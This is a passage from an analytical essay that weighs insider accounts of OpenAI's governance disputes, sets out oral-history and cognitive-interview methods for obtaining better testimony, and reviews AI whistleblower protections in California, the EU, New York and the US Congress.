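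There is much less evidence for the letter. The two reports may not conflict, since Sutskever was both a researcher and a director. Staff who wrote to him could have thought they were writing to the board, while the other directors might never have seen anything. This is a guess, but investigators could test it by asking each director separately what they received.

The published accounts of the directors' testimony at Musk's trial do not mention Q* or the letter. According to The Mendocino Voice, McCauley described "buckets of concerns" about Altman: resistance to oversight, lies, and worries that senior leaders had raised. Toner told jurors that there was no single cause. Musk's first complaint against OpenAI, in 2024, had discussed Q*, so his lawyers could have asked about it. But by 2026 they were arguing mainly about a charity and its money, and newspapers report only a fraction of what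 witnesses say. The omission is therefore weak evidence that the letter did not matter to the directors, and almost no evidence that it did not exist. The full trial transcripts would be better evidence than the press coverage.

The story has since been repeated in a congressional letter, which makes it look better sourced than it is. Warren and Trahan wrote that the board removed Altman partly because of "concerns over commercializing advances before understanding the consequences". Their footnote cites the Reuters article, so the claim still depends on the same two unnamed people.

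### OpenAI's exit agreements

The people who complained about OpenAI's exit agreements had the documents. In May 2024 Vox reported that the company asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose their vested equity. Jacob Hilton, a former researcher, wrote on X that he had signed to keep his equity. Kokotajlo had refused to sign, but both men knew the terms first-hand.

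In a post quoted by Fortune (2024), Altman conceded that the provision had been in OpenAI's documents and said it should never have been in any of them, though he wrote that "we never clawed anything back." He called it one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running OpenAI, and added, "I did not know this was happening and I should have."

A few days later Vox published some of the documents. They included papers, signed by Altman on 10 April 2023, for the company that holds OpenAI employees' equity. These papers gave OpenAI broad power to take back former employees' shares or stop them from selling. Jason Kwon, by then the chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, the head of personnel, had signed a termination letter telling a departing employee to sign a release within 60 days to keep any vested equity. Kwon told Vox that his team had noticed the problem about a month earlier,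 and he took responsibility for how long it had lasted.

The documents show that Altman approved a power to take back equity, but not that he had read the clause or knew staff were using it to make people sign. His word "this" could refer to the clause or to its use. Todor Markov concluded that Altman had lied, but inattention would also explain the signature. An email from a lawyer explaining the clause to Altman would be much stronger evidence, as would a message to him about an employee who had objected to it.

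The documents don't contradict Altman's separate claim that OpenAI never took anyone's equity. But that claim is a weaker defence than it sounds, because if a threat gets nearly everyone to sign, the company never has to carry it out.

On 31 July 2024, OpenAI told a group of senators that it had voided the non-disparagement terms for all current and former employees. It said it had notified them in May and followed up in July. The next day Altman wrote on X that the old provisions had given OpenAI the right to cancel vested equity, "although it was never used". Warren and Trahan asked for copies of both notices to staff. They also asked whether the employee handbook, which OpenAI said allowed reports to any government agency, overrode the agreements people had signed.

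That question arose from a complaint whistleblowers had sent to the Securities and Exchange Commission that month. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. Altman's apology does not confirm this allegation, which goes further than the one he conceded.

### Computing power for the Superalignment team

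In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to this problem over the next four years.

Both leaders left in May 2024. Leike wrote on X that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Four days later Fortune, citing about half a dozen unnamed people familiar with the team, reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and that its total had never come close to 20 percent.

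Leike was very well placed to know what his team asked for and received. He joined Anthropic soon afterwards, but that does little to weaken his claim, because colleagues could easily confirm or dispute a shortage of processors. Fortune's sources may have had equally good access, though "familiar with" is too vague to tell. They could also have been relying on one person's estimate of the percentage, because few researchers would know the company's total, which is needed to calculate a share.

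Altman agreed with Leike and said OpenAI had "a lot more to do", but he did not address the computing power. On 1 August 2024 he wrote that, as OpenAI had said in July 2023, it was committed to giving at least 20 percent of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company". This differs from the 2023 announcement, which concerned one research problem. Safety efforts across a company could include filtering harmful requests to ChatGPT.

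The promise was also worded loosely enough that people could honestly disagree about whether OpenAI broke it. OpenAI had called the team its main research bet on the problem but said it expected other teams to contribute, so some of the 20 percent might have gone to them. The promise also applied to computing power secured by July 2023, so if OpenAI's total had doubled by the following May, a fifth of the old amount would have been only a tenth of the new one. And more than three of the four years remained, so the company could say it had planned to supply most of the computing power later. That defence became much harder to make once OpenAI broke up the team.

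Reports of insider testimony can be right about an event but wrong about its date. The Mendocino Voice reports Rosie Campbell's testimony that she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would dissolve both her team and Superalignment. News outlets had reported the end of Superalignment in May of that year, so either Campbell or the reporter treated the two closures as one event. The mistake doesn't cast doubt on whether the teams closed, but it would mislead anyone trying to work out how long Superalignment had to use its computing power.

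Anyone with OpenAI's logs of who used its processors and the team's written requests could settle most of this within a day. Even without those records, Leike's testimony is good evidence that the team was short of computing power. The evidence that it received far less than 20 percent is reasonable, but it comes from people whose access to the facts readers cannot assess.

### The founders' talks of 2017

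Musk's lawsuit brought out far better records of OpenAI's early arguments about becoming a business. In its own history of the dispute, OpenAI says the founders realised in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year, more than a nonprofit could raise. It says Musk agreed that a for-profit company was necessary but wanted either full control of it or a merger with Tesla. Altman told the jury much the same in 2026. According to Axios, he added that Musk had wanted control to pass to his children after his death.

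Musk described himself as defending the charity during the same period. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports his argument that AI was safe only if people trying to profit from it did not control it. Under cross-examination, he accepted that his own for-profit lab, xAI, posed "some safety risk" for that reason. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*, he said he had never opposed for-profit AI companies in general, only turning a nonprofit into one, which he called "having your cake and eating it too".

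The emails suggest that each side remembered the part of 2017 that suited it. In a September email that OpenAI has published, Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that the structure under discussion could give him absolute control. Musk replied that they should either start something of their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit. PC Gamer quotes his warning that without a firm commitment he would be "a fool" providing "free funding for you to create a startup". Musk did negotiate over a for-profit company, as his opponents emphasize, and he did insist on a nonprofit when the talks failed, as he emphasizes.

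Altman's recollection about Musk's children warrants more caution. The remark is strange enough to be memorable, but Altman described it under oath more than eight years later, in a case where it helped him. A note made the same day would be much stronger evidence.

Brockman kept such notes in a private journal, which became public in January 2026, when Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss the case before trial. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* describes the sequence of events she relied on. In September 2017 Shivon Zilis, a go-between who later sat on OpenAI's board, emailed Musk that Brockman would "like to continue with the non-profit structure". Two months later Brockman wrote privately that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because if they were forming a b-corp (a public benefit corporation) three months later, "then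 it was a lie".

In another diary entry, Brockman wrote that it would be "morally bankrupt" to convert OpenAI without Musk (Swift, 2026, *Diary of OpenAI co-founder threatens trouble in looming US trial against Musk*).

Brockman wrote these entries as events happened, apparently only for himself, so hindsight and a wish to impress readers can't have shaped them much. They are the best evidence of his thinking in late 2017, but much less clear as evidence that he deceived anyone. When he wrote that he couldn't truthfully promise something, he may have been planning to promise it anyway or deciding not to. *Personal diary of OpenAI’s Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit* (Yuan, 2026) reports Brockman's testimony that he never committed to Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. The journal is compatible with that testimony. So is the September email, since someone can like a structure without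 promising to keep it.

The most important question is therefore what Brockman told Musk's side after writing the entry. According to the judge's order, quoted by the legal blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), both Altman and Brockman gave Zilis further assurances about the nonprofit in late 2017 and early 2018. If Brockman gave his assurances without reservation and expected her to pass them on, his testimony that he made no commitment becomes hard to accept. But a message from Zilis about what he said is second-hand, and she had close ties to Musk. The judge found only that jurors could read the notes as showing an intention to deceive. She had to give Musk the benefit of the doubt at that stage, and she did not decide whether that reading was correct.

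OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), published as the entries came out, mainly argues that Musk quoted selectively and that the entries tell a very different story in context. In its clearest example, Musk's filing says he wanted OpenAI to stay "essentially philanthropic", but a longer extract from the same 2017 remarks shows him discussing a change from a nonprofit to a b-corp or an ordinary company. The correction is fair, but OpenAI also chose where its extract began and ended and which words to highlight. Historians should work from the complete entries and call notes in the court file wherever the court has released them.

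OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in 2019, well over a year after the journal entry and a year after Musk had left. Brockman had worried about a conversion within three months. The longer gap makes it more plausible that plans changed, though the delay could equally have been deliberate. The jury did not resolve which explanation was right, because it found only that Musk had sued too late.

### Why these outcomes do not give an accuracy rate

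| Case | Confirmed | Contradicted | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| India test | Bing used an early GPT-4 without the joint board's approval | Microsoft's first denial | Who at OpenAI knew, and when |
| Q* letter | OpenAI had a project called Q* | Nothing conclusively | Whether the board received a letter, and whether it mattered |
| Exit agreements | The terms put vested equity at risk | Nothing conclusively | Whether Altman knew how staff were using them |
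| Superalignment | OpenAI promised the 20 percent | Nothing conclusively | How much computing power the team received |
| 2017 talks | Musk and the others discussed a for-profit company | The idea that Musk rejected any for-profit plan | Whether Brockman or Altman misled Musk about the nonprofit |

Any score based on such a table depends on how the person counting divides up each case. The insiders were right about the India test and the exit agreements, so one person might count two claims in five as confirmed. Another might count Q* as a success because the project existed, or as a failure because the directors have not supported the story about the letter.

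Five cases are also far too few to show how often insider claims are correct. Even if a researcher had drawn them at random and two had proved correct, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 85 percent. But these cases are not a random sample. They all concern one company, Kokotajlo was a source for two of them, and they became well known partly because a denial was discredited or a billionaire went to court. The sample also leaves out claims that reporters quickly rejected and true claims that employees were too afraid to share.

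A claim may be open only because the evidence needed to check it isn't public, which doesn't make it doubtful. Kokotajlo's claim about India would still be open if Microsoft had not changed its answer, though it would have been just as true. Leike's claim remains open because OpenAI has not published its computing logs. To calculate a real accuracy rate, a researcher would have to list every checkable claim in a set of articles before knowing how any of them turned out, then try to obtain records for all of them. Even that rate would cover only claims that reporters had chosen to print, and the labs would still control many of the records needed to check them.

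## How can interviewers obtain better accounts?

Most of the open questions in the OpenAI cases are about what someone knew or promised. An interviewer's methods affect how much the people involved recall and how accurately they recall it. Historians have learned a good deal about preserving full accounts and comparing them with documents, and psychologists have tested which ways of asking questions produce more correct details.

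### What oral historians do

An oral historian records a long interview with a narrator, someone who lived through an event, and usually deposits it in an archive. *Oral History Best Practices* (2018), from the Oral History Association, the American professional body, advises interviewers to study the subject first, prepare an open-ended outline, and ask follow-up questions when an answer is superficial. Narrators can refuse to discuss a subject, and they answer in their own style.

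The archive keeps the whole recording, so later users can hear the question as well as the answer. Readers of a news story about an AI lab rarely see the question, so if a source calls a launch "reckless", they don't know whether the source chose that word or agreed to it when the reporter suggested it.

Oral historians don't assume that narrators are right. History Matters' *Interpreting Oral History*, a guide for students, recommends comparing an interview with documents and other interviews. When these sources conflict, the historian should look for a reason. The narrators may have been in different positions, the written source may be biased, or later events may have changed what people remember.

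### When a false memory is evidence

In 1949 a young steelworker named Luigi Trastulli died in Terni, Italy, in a clash with police during a protest against the North Atlantic Treaty. When the oral historian Alessandro Portelli interviewed people there decades later, they routinely got the date, place and reason wrong. Some moved the death to 1953, when mass layoffs at the steelworks led to street fighting. Portelli thought they had changed the story to make the death less senseless. In a passage that History Matters quotes, he argued that "errors, inventions, and myths lead us through and beyond facts to their meanings."

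Memories of voting for John F. Kennedy are a simpler example. He won 49.7 percent of the vote in 1960, but after his assassination almost two-thirds of Americans remembered having voted for him. Their answers don't show how many people voted for him, but they are good evidence of how the assassination changed people's feelings about him.

The same reasoning can help an inquiry into how a lab's staff came to distrust its management. Suppose twenty former employees of the imaginary lab remember it breaking up the safety team just after a launch, when it did so four months before the launch. They evidently connect the two events, which might help explain why some of them stopped raising objections, and an investigator could ask them whether it does. But their memories are not evidence that the launch led to the breakup, because the breakup came first.

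Portelli's argument doesn't help with questions such as who approved a release, what the tests found or whether a company broke the law. It also works only if other evidence has already established the facts. Portelli could interpret the errors about Trastulli because he knew when and how Trastulli had died, whereas an investigator with no records can't tell a revealing error from a correct memory. A single error may also mean nothing. Rosie Campbell's account appears to merge two team closures at OpenAI, which is more likely to be ordinary confusion, by her or by the reporter, than a clue to what the closures meant to her. An executive who falsely denies having seen a warning can't defend the denial by saying that the period felt that way.

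### Bringing participants and documents together

In the 1980s James Blight and Janet Lang developed critical oral history, a method for obtaining accounts from people who had made decisions at the highest level. According to the Balsillie School, it combines the memories of former decision-makers, declassified documents from all the countries involved, and scholars' analysis. Blight and Lang have organised more than two dozen conferences using this method.

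For several days, the participants sit at a table with scholars who have studied the crisis and with stacks of documents, many only recently released. They bring no prepared papers. UNH Magazine's *Wage Peace, Not War* describes the scholars and documents as a way to jog memories and to check them, since they may be "faulty, incomplete or self-serving".

The first conference, in 1987, brought together ageing members of President Kennedy's circle, including his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, to discuss the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. David Welch, a scholar who took part, told UNH Magazine that the group realised it also needed to know what the other side had been feeling. Later conferences added Soviet officials and then Cubans, including Fidel Castro. The Americans learned things they could not have remembered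 because they had never known them. The Wilson Quarterly's *Annals of Blinksmanship* reports that the sessions revealed Soviet weapons in Cuba beyond the intermediate-range missiles.

A similar meeting could help establish who made the first approach in the brief merger talks between OpenAI and Anthropic. People from both companies, with their phone logs and messages in front of them, could probably settle it in an afternoon. But they would have to agree to attend, and companies facing lawsuits have good reasons to keep such messages private. It may take years before they are willing, since Blight and Lang's first conference took place 25 years after the crisis.

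The method makes memory conformity more likely because participants hear one another's versions. They may also perform for former opponents. An organiser can reduce these problems by recording each participant alone beforehand, without documents. If someone's account then changes during the group session, historians can compare it with the earlier recording and see what prompted the change.

### Robert Kennedy and the secret tapes

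President Kennedy secretly recorded many of his advisers' meetings during the Cuban missile crisis. His brother Robert, the attorney general, attended them and wrote a memoir, *Thirteen Days*, published in 1969, a year after Robert died. The memoir portrays him as a voice for restraint. Sheldon Stern, the historian at the John F. Kennedy Library, was the first outsider to hear the recordings. He expected them to match the book but found discrepancies, which he lists in History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis ExComm Meetings*.

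| Claim in *Thirteen Days* | What Stern found on the tapes |
|---|---|
| Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, often could not attend | Rusk attended 19 of the 20 recorded meetings |
| Robert Kennedy supported a blockade of Cuba | He went on pressing for an invasion, and later suggested bombing the missile base first |
| In the first five days, the morality of a surprise attack took up more time than anything else | He raised the question, but it did not dominate |
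| He proposed ignoring a Soviet offer to trade the missiles in Cuba for American ones in Turkey | The president resisted nearly all his advisers, who wanted to reject the trade, and secretly accepted it |

John Dean got conversations wrong but was right about the Watergate cover-up. Stern's evidence indicates that Robert Kennedy was wrong about something much more important, his own position in the argument. A reader who allowed for ordinary forgetting would still have believed Kennedy's main story.

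Documents can also mislead. Robert Kennedy's biographer, Arthur Schlesinger, had special access to his papers and found a remark from the first day of the Cuban missile crisis in which Kennedy warned that bombing the missile sites would "kill an awful lot of people". Schlesinger took it as proof that Kennedy had opposed military action from the start. The remark was genuine, but the tape shows that Kennedy was arguing that bombing was too weak a response and that the United States should invade. Schlesinger could not have known this before the tapes were opened. An interviewer who confronts a witness with a document should therefore bring the whole document and look for what came before and after it.

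Stern calls the memoir's account of the meetings "largely fictional". The tapes support this charge on the points they cover, but they don't include conversations outside the recorded meetings, and a recording is a poor test of Kennedy's claim that some advisers seemed to lose their judgement under pressure. Stern's evidence about Kennedy's motive is weaker. He reports that an aide, Kenneth O'Donnell, read a draft and told Kennedy, "I thought your brother was president during the missile crisis," and Kennedy replied, "He's not running, and I am." Stern heard the story in 2011 from another member of the White House staff, and in a different version Kennedy says only that his brother wouldn't mind.

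A Soviet record is better evidence that Kennedy had his career in mind. In a declassified cable cited by The Wilson Quarterly, the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, reported that Kennedy handed back a formal letter recording the missile trade and said that such a document could do "irreparable harm" to his political future. Dobrynin may have wanted to impress his superiors, but he had little reason to invent that remark.

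### Getting an account early

Witnesses preserve more of what they remember if they write it down soon after the event, before they talk to each other. Fiona Gabbert, Lorraine Hope and Ronald Fisher developed the self-administered interview for incidents with too many witnesses for police to interview promptly. Witnesses follow written instructions to think back to the scene, describe what happened in their own words, add details about the people involved, sketch the scene and note anything else, such as how well they could see.

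*A Meta-Analytic Review of the Self-Administered Interview* (Horry, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) combined the results of 19 studies. All the participants watched a staged event and completed the interview within an hour. On average, they reported about 23 more correct details and about three more incorrect ones than people who simply wrote down what they remembered (free recall). Their overall accuracy was about two percentage points lower. In one early experiment, people who completed the interview reported an average of 71 correct details and nine errors, compared with 42 and five for free recall.

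People who had completed an early account also gave more correct details in a later interview, and their accuracy was about three points higher. The size of both benefits is uncertain, and only three of the 19 comparisons involved a delay of more than a week. When the comparison group had also answered structured questions, the advantage in the first account was too small to distinguish from chance, so careful prompting of any kind may work nearly as well. Gabbert and Hope, who offer the tool free, co-wrote the review, but studies involving the tool's developers did not produce significantly larger effects.

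This technique can't help with a memory that is already three years old, but a lab or its board could use it for decisions that are likely to matter. After a disputed vote, each director could write a private account that evening, before calling the others. The delay should be short, because in two studies Horry and colleagues describe, the gain in correct details shrank if people waited a day or more.

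### Asking the questions

Interviewers can use the cognitive interview, which the psychologists Fisher and Geiselman designed for police work, even years after an event. The interviewer asks witnesses to picture the surroundings and recall their state of mind at the time, then to report everything, including details that seem trivial or incomplete.

*The cognitive interview* (1999), the first meta-analysis of the method, covered 42 studies and nearly 2,500 people. The method increased correct details by 0.87 standard deviations and errors by 0.28. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in a cognitive interview recalled more correct details than about 81 percent of people in an ordinary one, but made more errors than about 61 percent of them. *The Cognitive Interview* (Memon, Meissner and Fraser, 2010) reviewed 25 years of research and again found a large increase in correct details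 and a small increase in errors. People did not invent details at a higher rate, and older adults benefited more than younger ones.

This trade-off is usually good for an investigation, because most of the additional details are right and the investigator can check them before relying on them. It is worse for a reporter who intends to print a striking detail without checking it. Nearly all this research concerns brief events, such as a filmed crime. A lab employee has to recall months of meetings in which the important facts are what people said and decided, so the gains may not be as large.

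Free recall should come first, because every question gives the witness some information. A witness who has described the release unprompted can't have taken the details from the interviewer. Interviewers should also let witnesses return to a story. In *The Lost and Found Humanity of Giuseppe Di Porto*, Portelli (2025) describes an interview with Di Porto, an Auschwitz survivor, who said he had found a spoon in the camp and given it to another prisoner, though he could have traded it for a ration of bread. An hour later, while talking about work, Di Porto told the story again and added that before this happened he had often thought of killing himself. Portelli would not have learned why the story mattered so much if he had stopped Di Porto for repeating himself.

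Interviewers should then move from general to specific questions without supplying the answer. An interviewer who asks "What did the safety team say when the chief executive overruled it?" has assumed that she did overrule it, so "What happened after the safety team spoke?" is a better question. Asking again after a witness has said "I don't know" also puts pressure on the witness, and it led Dean to vouch for words he had never used.

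A timeline helps a witness separate meetings that have merged in memory. The witness lists events in order on paper and places them relative to events in their own life, such as a holiday or a change of desk. They should mark which dates they remember and which they have worked out. Press articles are a poor way to date events at this stage because the witness may absorb the reporter's version along with the date.

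Interviewers should ask the witness "How do you know?" after every important claim, because someone reading the account years later could only guess at the answer.

A second interview is usually worthwhile. In *Are two interviews better than one?*, witnesses recalled new details in a second cognitive interview, but they also made more errors in total, and accuracy across both interviews was slightly lower than in the first alone. Having the same interviewer both times did not affect the number of correct details. A second interview also lets the interviewer ask about things missed in the first. Portelli writes that he regrets not asking Di Porto about his later relationship with the man who received the spoon.

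### Consent and sealed interviews

Narrators talk more freely when they know what will happen to the recording. Under the Oral History Association's *OHA Statement on Ethics* (2018), the interviewer explains the project's aims, its risks and the many ways others may use the interview, and obtains informed consent before starting. Where possible, narrators should review the recording or transcript before anyone else can use it. They may be able to correct mistakes, delete passages, keep the interview closed until a set date or decline to release it.

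Letting narrators review their transcripts improves accuracy when they correct a name or a date, but it can reduce accuracy if a former employee talks to a lawyer or an old colleague and then removes the most important passage. The association accepts various forms of review, so an inquiry could agree with the narrator at the outset to add corrections as dated additions and keep the original in the archive. If the narrator may also make cuts, the transcript should mark where they are.

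Delaying an interview's release, known as an embargo, lets people speak candidly about colleagues they still work with, but the account may then arrive too late for a regulator to use. Since interviewees can restrict part of an interview, one compromise is to release what they say about dates and procedures soon and withhold their remarks about individuals for, say, ten years.

No archive can be certain of keeping such a promise. In 2001 Boston College began the Belfast Project, which interviewed former members of armed groups in Northern Ireland. According to a press account quoted in *Archives Beyond the Pale* (2013), interviewers assured participants that each recording would stay sealed until the participant died. Courthouse News' *Britain Inches Closer Toward Confidential IRA Interviews* describes a weaker promise, of confidentiality "to the extent that American law allows". In 2011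 the US Justice Department, acting for Britain, subpoenaed the college for material on Jean McConville, whom the Provisional IRA had murdered in 1972. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reports that a federal appeals court found 11 of the interviews relevant to the case and ordered the college to hand them over.

The Oral History Association tells archives to make clear that a subpoena may override an access restriction, and in its ethics statement it warns interviewers not to make promises they can't keep. John Neuenschwander, who writes on oral history and the law, thinks interviewers who have promised people anonymity have an ethical responsibility to contest a subpoena for their names. They may still lose, so narrators should know before recording starts that lawyers in a case like Musk's could demand a recording about a lab, just as they demanded a memo and a private journal.

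### An interview plan for a release decision

Suppose the former employee of the imaginary lab agrees to describe how the lab decided to release a model after nine days of testing. Two sessions of about two hours each, a week apart, should be enough to cover one decision.

1. The interviewer reads the public record and draws up a chronology, but doesn't show it to the employee. The employee gives written consent, takes legal advice on any confidentiality agreement, and keeps old messages safe without rereading them.
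2. The recording opens with the names, date, place and subject. The interviewer asks, "Who have you discussed this with, and what have you read about it?"
3. "Think back to where you were when you first heard of a release date. Tell me everything you remember from then until the launch, and say when you're unsure." The interviewer doesn't interrupt.
4. The employee draws a timeline.
5. For each meeting on it, the interviewer asks what happened, who was there, and whether the employee remembers people's words or only the sense of them.
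6. For each important claim, the interviewer asks, "How do you know?"
7. "How would the chief executive describe this? When did the lab delay a launch, or follow the safety team's advice?"
8. In the second session, the employee describes the decisive meeting again without notes. Only then does the interviewer bring out documents, one at a time and complete, and ask what each one changes.
9. The interviewer asks about shares, new employers and disputes with the lab, and about which records or people could prove the account wrong.

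The employee might begin by repeating what he told the reporter about the shortened tests, the chief executive's remark at the Monday meeting and the managers who "always" overrode the safety team. In answer to question six, he says he saw the access logs for the nine days but heard about the eight-week plan from a colleague. His timeline places the Monday meeting in a week when the chief executive was abroad, so he may have the wrong week, or she may have joined by video. When asked about delays, he remembers that the lab held back a model for a month the previous spring. He also changes his claim that managers "always" overrode the safety team, saying instead that he saw it happen twice.

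The resulting account is less dramatic than his first version but more useful, because an investigator now knows to look for the logs, the colleague and the chief executive's travel records. One interview can't establish how the lab made the decision, so the interviewer should use the same plan with people who supported the launch.

### Interviews with AI leaders

Published interviews with the heads of AI companies usually have a different purpose. The writer and podcaster Dwarkesh Patel calls his book *The Scaling Era* "an oral history of AI, 2019–2025". The Foundation for American Innovation's *Between Hype and History* (2026) notes that oral historians have traditionally recorded people without much power, such as steelworkers and miners. Patel instead talks to Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and about a dozen other executives, researchers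 and engineers. He is less interested in their careers than in their ideas, the trends they see and what they expect AI to do.

Such interviews are a good source for what these people were willing to say in public about the future on a particular date. If an executive later claims to have foreseen a danger or expected a technique to fail, a historian can compare that claim with what the executive told Patel before the outcome was known.

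Public interviews with executives about AI trends are a poor source for how a lab made a particular decision. An executive in such an interview has no need to say who objected to a release or what the test results were, and has commercial and legal reasons to avoid both. The foundation's commentary argues that outsiders have recorded the industry badly and that understanding it requires being in the room with the engineers. An interview with a chief executive about trends does not provide that access. For a release decision, an hour with the engineer who ran the tests would probably be more useful.

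## How can courts, regulators and companies test an account?

An interviewer can only ask for the imaginary lab's access logs or the chief executive's travel records, but a court can order the lab to hand them over and make its staff answer questions under oath.

### What official powers add

In an American civil case, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and a judge settles disputes about what counts as relevant. Lawyers can ask for whole categories of messages, so they sometimes find material that every witness had forgotten or preferred not to mention. They can't find what nobody wrote down, or what a company deleted before it had a duty to keep it. That duty begins when a lawsuit is reasonably foreseeable. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge may tell jurors to presume that lost messages were unfavourable to the party that lost them, but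 only if that party meant to keep them from the other side. A lab that routinely deletes its chats after 30 days, long before any dispute, may have broken no rule.

An oath discourages lies, but it doesn't prevent honest mistakes, and some evasive answers aren't perjury. In a bankruptcy hearing, a lawyer asked the film producer Samuel Bronston whether he had ever had any Swiss bank accounts. He replied, "The company had an account there for about six months, in Zurich." This was true, but Bronston had also had a personal account in Geneva. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court overturned his perjury conviction because his answer was literally true and the lawyer should have pressed him. An executive asked whether she saw a test report might likewise reply that such reports usually went to her deputy.

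Lying to a federal investigator about a material fact can be a crime even without an oath, punishable by up to five years in prison. An insider therefore risks more by inventing a story for an official than for a reporter.

Cross-examination is best at exposing gaps in a witness's access, as when OpenAI's lawyer established that Sutskever had checked little of his memo. It is much worse at exposing a sincere false memory, and persistent questioning can create errors, as it did with John Dean. Lawyers also ask only what might help their client, so a trial can leave out questions that are important to historians.

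Legal protection makes some witnesses willing to speak, though it doesn't test what they say. Its weakness is that an employee usually has to prove why the company acted against them. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell why OpenAI dismissed her.

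### Why a court may refuse what a regulator can use

The Federal Rules of Evidence define hearsay as an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it asserts is true. Judges generally exclude it because the opposing lawyer can't cross-examine the person who made it. If a claim has passed through several people, each step needs its own exception. The story that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out would have had trouble meeting that standard, since Sutskever got it from Murati, who got it from Lightcap.

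The exceptions to the hearsay rule admit much of what historians value, including many routine business records. A party's own statements can also be used against that party, so Musk's lawyers could confront Brockman, a defendant, with his journal. And a statement isn't hearsay if it's offered for some purpose other than proving that it's true. Sutskever's memo is evidence of what the directors had read before they voted, even if every allegation in it was wrong.

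The rule is crude, because it can exclude a careful colleague's account along with a rumour. Courts accept this partly because jurors, unlike regulators, can't make their own inquiries. Kokotajlo had only heard that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without approval, which would have made his account weak evidence at a trial. But he named a company, a country and a model, so an official with the power to demand records would know which ones to request. Once the records arrive, the official should cite them instead of the tip, because citing both as separate findings would count the same lead twice.

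### California's SB 53

California's main protections for lab employees come from *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026. The law applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

The law protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute by helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping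 its developer's or user's control.

Other employees are protected if they report a violation of the law, including SB 53 itself. If the imaginary lab is a large developer and its published safety framework promised eight weeks of testing, any employee could report the nine-day test as a breach of that framework. If the framework gave no figure, protection might be limited to "covered" employees with reasonable cause to believe that the shorter test created a catastrophic danger.

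It is unclear how many employees SB 53 covers. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a broad reading could include anyone who works on information security, while a narrow one might include only part of the safety team. The law excludes contractors, although labs often hire them to test models. A California State Assembly analysis lists their removal among the bill's late amendments. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that these amendments also weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

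Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to each person who uses it. Officers and directors, except those accused in a report, must see the reports and responses at least quarterly. These rules would have been useful at OpenAI in 2023, when complaints reached the directors through a private memo.

A covered employee can also report to a federal authority or to the state's Attorney General, who runs a whistleblower hotline. The Attorney General refers calls to the appropriate agency and, from January 2027, must publish anonymised annual figures. The Institute for Law & AI warns that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger involves no violation of the law. An accurate report of such a danger could therefore reach an official who can do little to check it.

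If the employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report probably contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. This makes an unexplained dismissal much harder to defend. The administrative fine is only $10,000 per violation, which is negligible for a large lab, but a lawsuit can cost far more.

### The European Union and New York

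The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects employees, contractors, shareholders, board members, job applicants and former staff, as well as colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation over a report. Since 2 August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. People who report need reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and that it concerns a breach, which can be one that has not happened yet but is likely to.

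National authorities must normally acknowledge a report within seven days, follow up on it diligently and give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases. Each member state decides whether its authorities must accept anonymous reports. Someone who reports anonymously and is later identified still has protection.

The European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened its own reporting channel in November 2025. It accepts anonymous reports, in any official EU language, from people with a professional connection to a model's developer. Officials can ask follow-up questions through an encrypted inbox without learning the person's name, which largely solves the main problem with a fully anonymous tip. The office can also demand documents from developers, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them for supplying misleading information.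 However, the Directive's deadlines bind national authorities, not the AI Office, so a person who reports to the office can be less sure when they will get an answer.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety protocols and report incidents. It has no whistleblower section, so New York staff rely on the state's general labour law, which covers contractors as well as employees. That law protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even when nobody has broken a law and far fewer than 50 people are in danger.

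### The federal bill

Senators Chuck Grassley, Chris Coons and four others introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in the U.S. Congress on 15 May 2025, and it went to the Senate's health and labour committee. Grassley's office reports in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support. The act was still a bill in August 2026. The only enacted law in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list that the law firm updated on 3 August, is the TAKE IT DOWN Act on intimate images and deepfakes.

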